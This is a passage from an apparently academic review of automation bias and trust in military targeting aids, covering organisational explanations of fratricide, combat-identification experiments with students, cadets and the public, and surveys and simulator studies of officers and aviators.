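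Headquarters can also influence a crew through its warnings. Bode and Watts quote an Iranian commander on the 2020 shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. He said that the air-defence network was on its highest alert and that the crew had heard several times that cruise missiles were coming. If this is true, the crew's superiors had led the crew to expect hostile tracks before the airliner appeared.

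### From a demand for speed to an undetected error

An invented example shows how these pressures can build on one another in a targeting cell. Four analysts each work ten hours a day. Together they check 40 targets a day that a decision-support system has nominated, with an hour for each. Five per cent of the nominations are wrong, and the analysts catch 80 per cent of those errors. For simplicity, they never reject a correct nomination.

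1. The command wants more strikes and raises the number of nominations to 200 a day. It adds no analysts.
2. Each review now gets 12 minutes. The analysts have no time to look for older imagery or call another unit, so they catch only 40 per cent of the errors.
3. Approval becomes a habit. Nearly every nomination passes, approving takes one click, rejecting requires a written reason, and the supervisor asks only about the backlog. The analysts search less carefully and now catch 20 per cent of the errors.
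4. Nobody inspects most of the sites after a strike, so the errors that get through stay hidden.

| Stage | Errors caught | Nominations rejected | Wrong targets approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour per review | 80% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Twelve minutes per review | 40% | 2% | 6 |
| Approval has become a habit | 20% | 1% | 8 |

Most of the damage happens at the second stage, before anyone's trust has changed. Wrong approvals rise fifteenfold because there are five times as many nominations and the analysts miss three times the share of errors. A researcher who arrived at the third stage might find high trust and blame it for the mistakes, even though the workload had produced much of that trust.

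The command may also misread its own figures. The rejection rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent although the software hasn't improved. A commander who judges the software by how often analysts reject its nominations will think it is wrong a quarter as often as before, and might then raise the quota again.

The result depends on how much accuracy the analysts lose when they have less time. If they still caught 80 per cent of errors in 12 minutes, they would approve two wrong targets a day instead of six or eight. A military could measure that loss by planting known errors in training runs and varying the time allowed.

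### When a procedure requires reliance

Some operators follow a machine because they are ordered to. Kahn and colleagues (2026) argue that if a standard procedure requires personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, any bad results come from senior officers' decisions, not from the operator's automation bias. Strictly speaking, a procedure can require people to rely on an algorithm but not to trust it.

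An organisation may be right to tell operators not to intervene in an automated process. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and their corrections would make a crash more likely. In its flight manual, the Navy tells them to stay out of the loop but watch closely.

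Other rules are more dangerous. The 1991 Aegis training manual that warned sailors about faulty IFF also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct reply. An officer who fires on a friendly jet under this rule may have no bias to correct, and retraining her would leave the rule in place for the next officer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that team experiments could separate obedience to a rule from automation bias. One way would be to give every team the same imperfect aid, order half of them to follow it, and ask each member for a private judgement before the team acts. Members who privately call an output wrong but follow it anyway are obeying the rule. If members' private judgements move towards the wrong output even without an order, that suggests automation bias. Outside a laboratory, the two will often mix. An officer may have formal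 permission to override a system but know that doing so would hurt her career, and years of compulsory reliance may change what she believes.

### What could prove these accounts wrong

Organisational explanations are easy to produce after an accident, because every armed force has some outdated procedure, tired crew or awkward display, and an investigator who looks for one will find it. Perrow's theory is particularly hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and a system that looks dangerous but has had no accidents may not have had one yet.

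The sociotechnical accounts make some predictions that the single-operator models don't. If reliance depends mainly on the organisation, operators who move to another unit should soon behave like their new colleagues, rather than keep their old habits as they would if it depended mainly on the person. Changing a default mode or doubling the staff should also change the number of errors, even if trust scores stay the same. If reliance instead followed individual trust scores and barely responded to such changes, that would count against the sociotechnical claim.

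Comparing Patriot and Aegis is a rough test of the theory that doctrine shapes trust. If the Army favours the machine and the Navy favours human judgement, Army crews should accept too many wrong outputs and Navy crews should reject too many right ones. The Patriot fratricides of 2003 fit this pattern. The Vincennes fits only if its crew rejected Aegis's output, which Ding's account puts in doubt. The Gettysburg fits badly, because its sailors assumed that their IFF was working although the Navy had warned an earlier generation against that assumption. Practical drift could explain why the crew's behaviour differed from the manual, but a theory that relies on drift whenever a crew ignores doctrine can explain any result.

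Ding's theory is easier to check, because it predicts that someone knew about the hazard, or could have found it, before the accident. Documents can show whether this is true. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis tests could guess the direction and timing of the threats. They interviewed people between September 1987 and March 1988, before the Vincennes fired, so hindsight can't explain that criticism. But three of Ding's four cases are accidents, and many waterfall systems have run for years without one. To show that the process raises the risk, researchers would need accident rates per hour of use for systems developed in both ways. If the rates were the same for similar tasks, Ding's theory would be much weaker.

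Testing Snook's and Leveson's accounts would also require records from before an accident. Auditors could compare written procedures with actual practice in many units, or list missing controls and feedback, and then track accidents and near misses. If the units with the widest gaps did not later have more of either than the others, drift and poor control would seem to be ordinary features of military life that investigators notice only after something has gone wrong.

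## Experiments on identifying targets with automated advice

Researchers cannot rerun an accident to see whether a crew that trusted its equipment more or less would have held fire, but in a laboratory they can decide in advance when an automated aid will give wrong advice and count how often people follow it. Several research groups have done this with simple versions of combat identification, in which participants decide, with advice from an aid, whether a soldier, an aircraft or a building is friendly or hostile. Some conclude that people trust such aids far too much, and others that people mostly ignore them. Much of the disagreement comes from how reliable the researchers made the aid and which trials they counted.

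### Early experiments with soldiers and artillery

In the early 2000s, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The researchers set the aid's error rate relative to each student's, so that a good aid made about half as many errors. When students chose whether their reward should depend on their own answers or the aid's, most chose their own, even after hearing that the aid had done better. Other experiments in the series suggest that they did so because they had seen the aid make mistakes. Students began with a high opinion of the aid, but after seeing its mistakes they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

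In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants choose enemy targets and match them with friendly units under time pressure, using an automated aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to engage. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, participants decided less accurately if it had made a recommendation than if it had only organised information, presumably because people who work from the information themselves are more likely to notice an error. When the 60 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds.

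*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested an aid modelled on equipment that sends a soldier an electronic challenge and waits for a reply. The aid gave one of two answers: "friend", which was always right, or "unknown", which meant only that it had received no valid reply. Either 67 or 80 per cent of the "unknown" answers referred to enemies and the rest to friendly soldiers, so anyone who fired at every "unknown" would have shot a friend a third or a fifth of the time. Participants who knew the percentage relied on "unknown" more appropriately than those who had to work it out. The jets that the Gettysburg fired on were also tagged "unknown".

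### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

These experiments used small groups, largely students. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers. Everyone did the same task:

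1. The participant learns to tell her own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail.
2. She does five practice rounds without a time limit and finds out after each whether she was right.
3. She does ten scored rounds, five easier and five harder. She has seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features are partly or completely hidden.
4. After her first answer, an adviser gives its own. She reads that the adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it has either undergone extensive testing and training or is still undergoing them. The researchers randomise both descriptions, as well as whether the advice is right.
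5. She keeps her first answer or changes it. In one of the nine conditions no advice arrives, and her first answer stands.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They had little reason to trust their own judgement, since they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who had got every one wrong.

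Randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same adviser is close to the ideal test of whether trust changes behaviour. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description affected people whose general trust in AI was above the median more, and hardly affected the rest. Participants followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in testing more than a human still in training.

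The curve in the paper's title relates reliance on AI to a person's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with no background in AI would avoid its advice, people with a little would follow it too readily, and people with a lot would fall in between. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that the chance of a person changing their answer on AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest level of background, rose to 25 per cent, and then fell to 16 per cent at the highest.

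This curve measures switching, which includes both correcting a mistake on good advice and abandoning a right answer on bad advice. The people at the peak may have been more biased, or more willing to take advice of any quality. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

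Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of consequential switches that were improvements rose with background in AI, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. However, researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have been better at the task for other reasons.

### West Point cadets against the public

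Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
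|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice, given that it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of percentages have different denominators. The figures of 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public are shares of all the rounds analysed, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. A commander estimating how often an officer will accept a bad recommendation needs the second pair. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public, but the cadets' 8.3 per cent is based on only 20 errors and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to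 12.1 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues count the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's initial answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

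That would explain the high figures. If half the rounds had correct advice, both groups "rejected" the correct advice about nine times in ten. This is hard to believe, because the cadets had answered 77 per cent of their practice rounds correctly on their own. Most of them probably had nothing to correct.

The nearly equal rates may also hide a difference between the groups. If people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public, cadets would have needed correcting in 23 of every 100 rounds with correct advice, and the public in 48. Given how often each group switched, cadets would have rejected about half of the corrections they needed and the public about four-fifths. This estimate is rough, because the cadets' share depends on about thirty switches and the practice rounds had no time limit. But it suggests that cadets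 may have been better at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, which the published comparison cannot show. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person who rejects a needed correction may be sure of her first answer without particularly distrusting the AI.

The groups differ in other ways that could explain the gap in automation bias. Cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but such knowledge may still affect how readily people take an algorithm's advice. The cadets were also 72 per cent male, against 43 per cent of the public, and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, and 45 per cent of those the course director emailed completed the survey, in return for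 a small bonus towards their grade.

Skill is probably the most important difference between the cadets and the public. Someone who can see that the wing is the wrong shape can reject bad advice whatever their attitude to AI. The gap between the two groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly, so the model may not fully adjust for it.

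In the same model, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so there is little evidence that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have protected them, but admit that they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, so some of the difference may have existed before their training.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6), while the description made almost no difference to the public. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is safer to use than the percentages themselves. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the "tested" adviser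 was wrong as often as the other, but it would help with a real system if the description were honest.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave participants much less evidence of their own. Each participant operated a simulated drone that visited twelve destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

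Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random. It contradicted their choice in half of the trials, whether or not they were right, and they got no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire could cause harm too.

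| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. The losses of 18 and 24 percentage points therefore apply to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Averaged over all trials, the losses from the robot's advice were roughly 9 and 12 points.

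The robot's human qualities made little difference to how much it influenced participants. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room influenced them no more than the same robot projected on a wall. In the second, participants reversed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that used facial expressions and gestures.

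Participants' initial uncertainty mattered more. In both experiments, those who kept their answer had started out about 66 per cent confident in it, while those who deferred to the robot had started out about 50 per cent confident. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred more often, and in the second experiment participants on average thought the robot was better at the task than they were.

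Given that belief, it was reasonable for participants to change their answers. When two advisers disagree about a question with two possible answers, it is better to follow the more accurate one, provided that enemies and friends are equally common and the advisers make their mistakes independently. The participants' mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was more accurate. The researchers had encouraged this belief by introducing the robot as a partner programmed to process this kind of imagery and by making it agree with the participant in the practice trial, though the robot also described itself as fallible.

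Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But each participant disagreed with the robot in six of twelve trials, which is weak evidence that it was guessing. A participant who was right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time in about 37 per cent of trials. Over twelve trials, she would have about a one-in-four chance of disagreeing with it six or more times.

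The direction of the reversals also matters for civilian harm. Participants were less likely to reverse their identification when they had first called a target a civilian. The odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high after they called a target an enemy as after they called it an ally. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. Some participants still changed "civilian" to "enemy" on the advice of a robot that was guessing.

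People may also resist a machine when they think it lacks the relevant competence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared a robot adviser with a human one on ethical decisions in military scenarios. Participants with the robot often wrote that a computer could not understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. Written comments are weaker evidence than observed choices, partly because people who followed the advice blindly might not say so. But these participants could judge the advice against their own moral views, while the drone operators had only a fading memory of a symbol.

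### Why some experiments find overtrust and others find undertrust

The two studies use different denominators, which exaggerates the contrast between their results. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of disagreements, and Horowitz and Kahn report them as a share of all rounds with advice. An adviser that is right half the time at random will disagree with a person in half the rounds, however accurate the person is. If participants in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, their 23 per cent reversal rate would be about 46 per cent of disagreements. That is still lower than Holbrook and colleagues' 58 and 67 per cent, but much closer.

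The aid's reliability limits which mistakes researchers can find. The advice in the drone experiments was random, so anyone who did better than chance could only lose accuracy by deferring to it. Every reversal therefore looks like overtrust, and no amount of stubbornness could look like undertrust. Dzindolet and colleagues' good aid made half as many errors as the student, so she usually did worse by insisting on her own answer. The same stubborn person would look well calibrated in the drone experiments and averse to algorithms with the good aid.

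Whether people in the nine-country survey overtrusted the AI depends on the standard. A participant who was right 53 per cent of the time and had heard that the AI was extensively tested had good reason to follow it whenever the two disagreed. By that standard people undertrusted the AI, since they probably kept their own answer in more than half of the disagreements. But the AI was right only half the time, so any deference to it was slightly too much. "Overtrust" can mean more trust than the aid deserved or more than the participant had reason to give, and the two differ when an experimenter misdescribes the aid.

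Some of the difference is real and matches what participants could see. In the drone task, participants could not check the robot's advice, and they deferred to it. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide, and they followed bad advice much less often, especially if they were good at the task. Cameron University students who saw the aid's errors lost trust in it, while the drone operators never learned whether the robot had been wrong. These results suggest that people defer to a machine when they are unsure, can't check it and haven't seen it fail, and ignore it when they are confident or have watched it make mistakes. No experiment has varied all of these conditions at once, so this pattern comes from comparing different tasks and people.

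### From a picture to a live target

The great strength of these experiments is that they randomize when the advice is wrong or the adviser disagrees, so differences in people's final answers must come from the advice. No accident inquiry can establish that about a crew's decisions. The evidence about trust is weaker. Only the descriptions of testing and training come close to manipulating trust, and they barely affected the public. The West Point researchers and Holbrook and colleagues asked about trust or the robot's intelligence after the task. A participant who has just followed a robot six times may call it intelligent to make sense of what she did.

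Nobody could be hurt in these studies, and the online participants who played drone operators earned $4.50 regardless of how many simulated civilians they killed. With real stakes, an officer who may kill an aircrew might check more carefully, or she might prefer to follow the machine so that the decision doesn't feel like hers alone. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

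The participants in the recent experiments who most resembled professional operators were cadets in an introductory course on international relations. Whether experience on the job makes people more sceptical is an open question. In Riley's earlier experiment, pilots relied on automation more than students did, whereas the cadets' results would suggest the opposite.

The aids were also wrong far more often than any system an armed force would knowingly install, and participants used them for only ten or twelve decisions, so the results show little about how people become less careful about checking a reliable system after months of use. None of the recent experiments tested errors of omission either, because only participants who received advice could then change their answer. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about mistakes like the one the Gettysburg's sailors made about their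 IFF.

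## What service members say they trust and what they do

Students, cadets and members of the public took most of the identification tests, so the results don't establish how experienced officers and pilots regard automation. Researchers have surveyed senior officers and the soldiers who direct air strikes, but surveys record only what people say, and most of these surveys were about imaginary systems. A few simulator studies have also recorded what operators do, which often differs from what they say.

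### What raises and lowers officers' trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

The survey used a conjoint design, a method from market research for finding out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The survey software randomly varied nine features: where the technology operated, its purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the civilian casualties, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, who regulated it,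 and which other country had adopted it. After each scenario, the officer rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 range.

Because the features vary independently, a researcher can isolate the effect of one by averaging over the others. Systems with the highest precision received an average rating of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for those with the lowest. The difference of 0.11, a little under half a point on the original five-point scale, is the *average marginal component effect* of precision.

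| Feature | Levels compared | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | 0–2 against the highest toll | about 0.78 against 0.47 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | 0.70 against 0.59 |
| Control | Shared by human and machine against fully autonomous | 0.68 against 0.59 |
| Regulation | International against none | 0.67 against about 0.58 |
| Contribution to the mission | High against medium | 0.67 against about 0.62 |

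(The figures marked "about" follow from the effects that Lushenko reports.)

Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and full autonomy further reduced their trust in AI used for strikes. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether an adversary had also adopted it. Officers trusted a system less once it killed more than about twenty civilians, however much it contributed to the mission.

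Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, but that effect may have little to do with trust. Trust matters when people are uncertain what a system will do, and these officers read how many civilians the system had killed before they rated it. One officer wrote that they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a view about acceptable harm. If a system killed as many civilians as its maker had forecast, it would be predictable, but officers would presumably still have given it a low rating.

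Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenarios describe equipment used in a war already under way, and in his summary for the Modern War Institute he treats the same survey as being about the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably weigh similar factors at both levels, and suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to read the answers as opinions about battlefield technology.

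He also concludes that officers are sceptical of working alongside AI, but their average ratings were about 0.65, or 3.6 out of five, which is closer to trust than distrust. Even the systems with the highest civilian toll were rated only just below the neutral midpoint. These averages don't measure how much officers trust the equipment they have, because the results depend on the mix of imaginary systems that the software happened to generate.

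### Cadets who tolerate more mistakes

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Nearly 500 completed it, giving over 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

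*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. People often explain such trust by saying that the young grew up with computers and understand them better. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and the philosopher Adam Henschke, Sparrow warned that growing up with a technology can also make people less critical of it than they should be.

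The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A cadet who accepts more false identifications to win a battle may understand the system's errors but mind them less. Her answer also might not predict what she would do when using the system. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they were a different group from Lushenko's cadets, whom he compared with senior officers rather than the public.

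On the podcast, Lushenko said cadets could be trained to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human troops. A survey taken at a single time is weak evidence for that, since only comparing cadets' trust before and after training would show whether the training worked.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve weapons they distrust. On the podcast, he attributed this problem to military leaders describing AI as essential to staying ahead of an enemy, so that officers learn to support it even if they have doubts. If he is right, an officer's approval is poor evidence of trust.

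The best figures on this gap come from a survey of the public. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022. In a conjoint experiment, they varied what the AI was used for (armed drones, police surveillance, driverless cars, surgery or social-media moderation), how autonomous and precise it was, and who regulated it. Respondents said how much they supported each use and how much they trusted it.

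Support exceeded trust for all five uses. The gap was largest for police surveillance, at 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by armed drones at 0.054. Kreps and colleagues call this a trust paradox, in which people support technology they do not trust.

The gap between support and trust is statistically clear but small, at a little over a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. A gap of that size would appear if about one respondent in five rated support one point higher than trust and everyone else rated the two equally. Average support and average trust were both above the midpoint. Most of the paradox could therefore come from people who trust a technology somewhat and support it slightly more. That would not be puzzling, because people can support a technology for reasons other than trust, as when a passenger supports automatic landing in fog because the alternative is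 worse.

In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues examined why people support AI. Fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, confidence in future safeguards and a belief that AI is an efficient substitute for people all played some part, but transparency did not. The analysis concentrated on software that replaces human judgement in moderating social media, so these reasons may not apply to drones or policing.

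Lushenko modelled his levels of precision and autonomy on this kind of public survey, so the officers' answers can be roughly compared with the public's. Raising precision from the lowest level to the highest increased the public's trust by 0.37 points out of five and the officers' by about 0.44. Full autonomy, compared with shared control, lowered the public's trust by about 0.14 points and the officers' by about 0.36. The officers' trust may have fallen further because they object more strongly than the public to machines acting alone, or because people in general object to this more strongly in war than in a car or an operating theatre.

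### Ground controllers under fire

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American troops about existing equipment. They published "Why Don't Troops Trust Drones" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 and a longer academic study in 2019. Their respondents included joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft to targets near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who help them. A mistaken strike could kill the people who had called for help.

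According to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, whether respondents preferred crewed aircraft or drones depended on the danger. They preferred crewed aircraft when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators were among those who disputed the findings.

These answers are closer to trust as Lee and See define it than a rating of an imaginary weapon is, because the respondents knew what it meant to depend on an aircraft. But they are only partly about automation, since a human crew flies an armed drone from a distant control station. A controller who prefers a jet may be choosing a pilot who shares some of the danger. He may also think the jet will arrive sooner or carry more weapons.

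A preference in a survey also differs from a choice in battle, where a controller may have to use whatever aircraft is overhead.

### Why a high rating is not calibrated trust

None of these surveys recorded safety outcomes. The casualties in Lushenko's scenarios were hypothetical details in the questions, and no survey tracked whether respondents with high trust later shot down more friendly aircraft or approved more strikes on the wrong building.

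On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke distinguished people's trust in a system from whether the system deserves it. Checking whether trust is calibrated means comparing the two, which requires knowing how reliable the system is at the task. Someone who rates their trust in an imaginary weapon at four out of five is neither overtrusting nor undertrusting it, because the weapon has no record.

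Stating the system's accuracy in the question only partly solves this. A system can be accurate overall even when most of its warnings are wrong, as with the ship's identification aid in the worked example, so an officer who reads only the overall figure may trust its warnings too much.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study which found that trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information on the interface. A trust score from one scenario and display may therefore not apply to another.

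### Seventeen aviators and four automated tasks

In a simulator study by Ranes and colleagues, published by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in November 2025, aviators' stated trust did not predict their use of automation. The makeup of the sample may explain this, as the seventeen aviators averaged 39 years of age and nearly 2,200 flight hours, and sixteen were men.

1. Before flying, each aviator completed a six-item questionnaire about their general propensity to trust automation.
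2. They practised the simulator until they were competent at its four tasks: watching system gauges, handling radio communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They did all four at once, with a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other.
3. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with the automation 70 per cent reliable and two with it 90 per cent reliable.
4. During each trial, they rated their workload at intervals.
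5. After each trial, they completed a twelve-item checklist on how far they trusted the automation.

The computer logged how often aviators handed a task to the automation unprompted (*delegation*), how often they accepted an on-screen prompt to do so (*compliance*), and how long the automation stayed on.

In the two questionnaires, aviators with a greater general propensity to trust automation also tended to report more trust after the trials, though the relationship was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The data showed no sign of a relationship between the trust they reported after a trial and either delegation (p = 0.99) or compliance (p = 0.39).

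The task mattered much more. Each task gave the seventeen aviators 68 opportunities to delegate, one per trial:

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Watching system gauges | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Judging by these figures, trust may have predicted so little partly because the checklist produced one score per trial, while the aviators decided separately about each task. One score could not explain why the same person handed over resource management but kept the radio. Asking how much the aviators trusted each helper might have predicted their choices better.

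Aviators delegated differently when prompted. They accepted prompts at similar rates in all four tasks, but their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Automation also tended to stay on longer when aviators had started it unprompted.

An aviator who used the automation for an extra tenth of the task scored about one point more. The prompts appeared when performance dipped, so poor performance also led to more use, which may have hidden some of the benefit. But aviators did not report a lower workload when they used more automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept monitoring it. If so, the time it stayed on overstates how much they trusted it, because the log does not record how closely they watched it.

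The result may also depend on the operator being able to turn the automation on and off. Patton calls this dynamic automation, as opposed to static automation, which is always present. In research on static automation, trust and accuracy both affect how much people depend on it, whereas a small body of research on dynamic automation suggests that accuracy doesn't. The aviators fit the dynamic pattern, since they used the 70 and 90 per cent versions about equally. An air-defence display that labels every track is closer to static automation, so an officer watching it may be more sensitive to its errors than the aviators were.

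### Pilots supervising simulated drones

A pilot who supervises several drones must decide which ones to trust. In laboratory studies, one unreliable machine has sometimes reduced people's trust in the reliable machines beside it. Researchers call this the *pull-down effect*. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for it in experienced fighter pilots in "Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?".

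*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which thirteen active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, each scenario with four drones. One drone malfunctioned in four of the scenarios, and none did in the other two. The pilots watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target.

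The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones, but it did increase their workload. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no apparent difference.

If these results hold up, the pilots could doubt one drone and still trust the others, which Lee and See call functional specificity. But a study of thirteen people could easily miss a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons asked for replication. The pilots' task also included looking for faulty drones, which may have helped them identify which drones were at fault. A pilot busy avoiding missiles might notice only that something is wrong with the swarm.

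### Equal trust, opposite behaviour

*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision Avoidance Task* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly why a trust score can fail to predict behaviour. In the experiment, 68 participants monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses.

Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had earlier distinguished two ways of depending on such an aid. They used "compliance" for acting when the aid raises an alarm and "reliance" for carrying on while it stays silent. They expected false alarms to affect compliance and misses to affect reliance.

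A false alarm is usually easier to notice than a miss, which might explain earlier differences in behaviour. Jackson and colleagues therefore made the two errors equally noticeable. Both reduced trust by a similar amount, but participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses and accepted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

This behaviour makes sense. Suppose two aids each watch 100 approaches, ten of which would end in a collision, and each makes four errors. The first raises six alarms, all correct, but misses four collisions. The second warns of all ten collisions but also raises four false alarms. Both are 96 per cent accurate and might earn the same trust score, but an operator should act at once on the first aid's alarms and keep watching when it is silent, and do roughly the reverse with the second.

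A questionnaire that gives one overall score cannot distinguish between these operators, even though one is more likely to dismiss a real warning and the other is more likely to miss a collision that the aid didn't flag.

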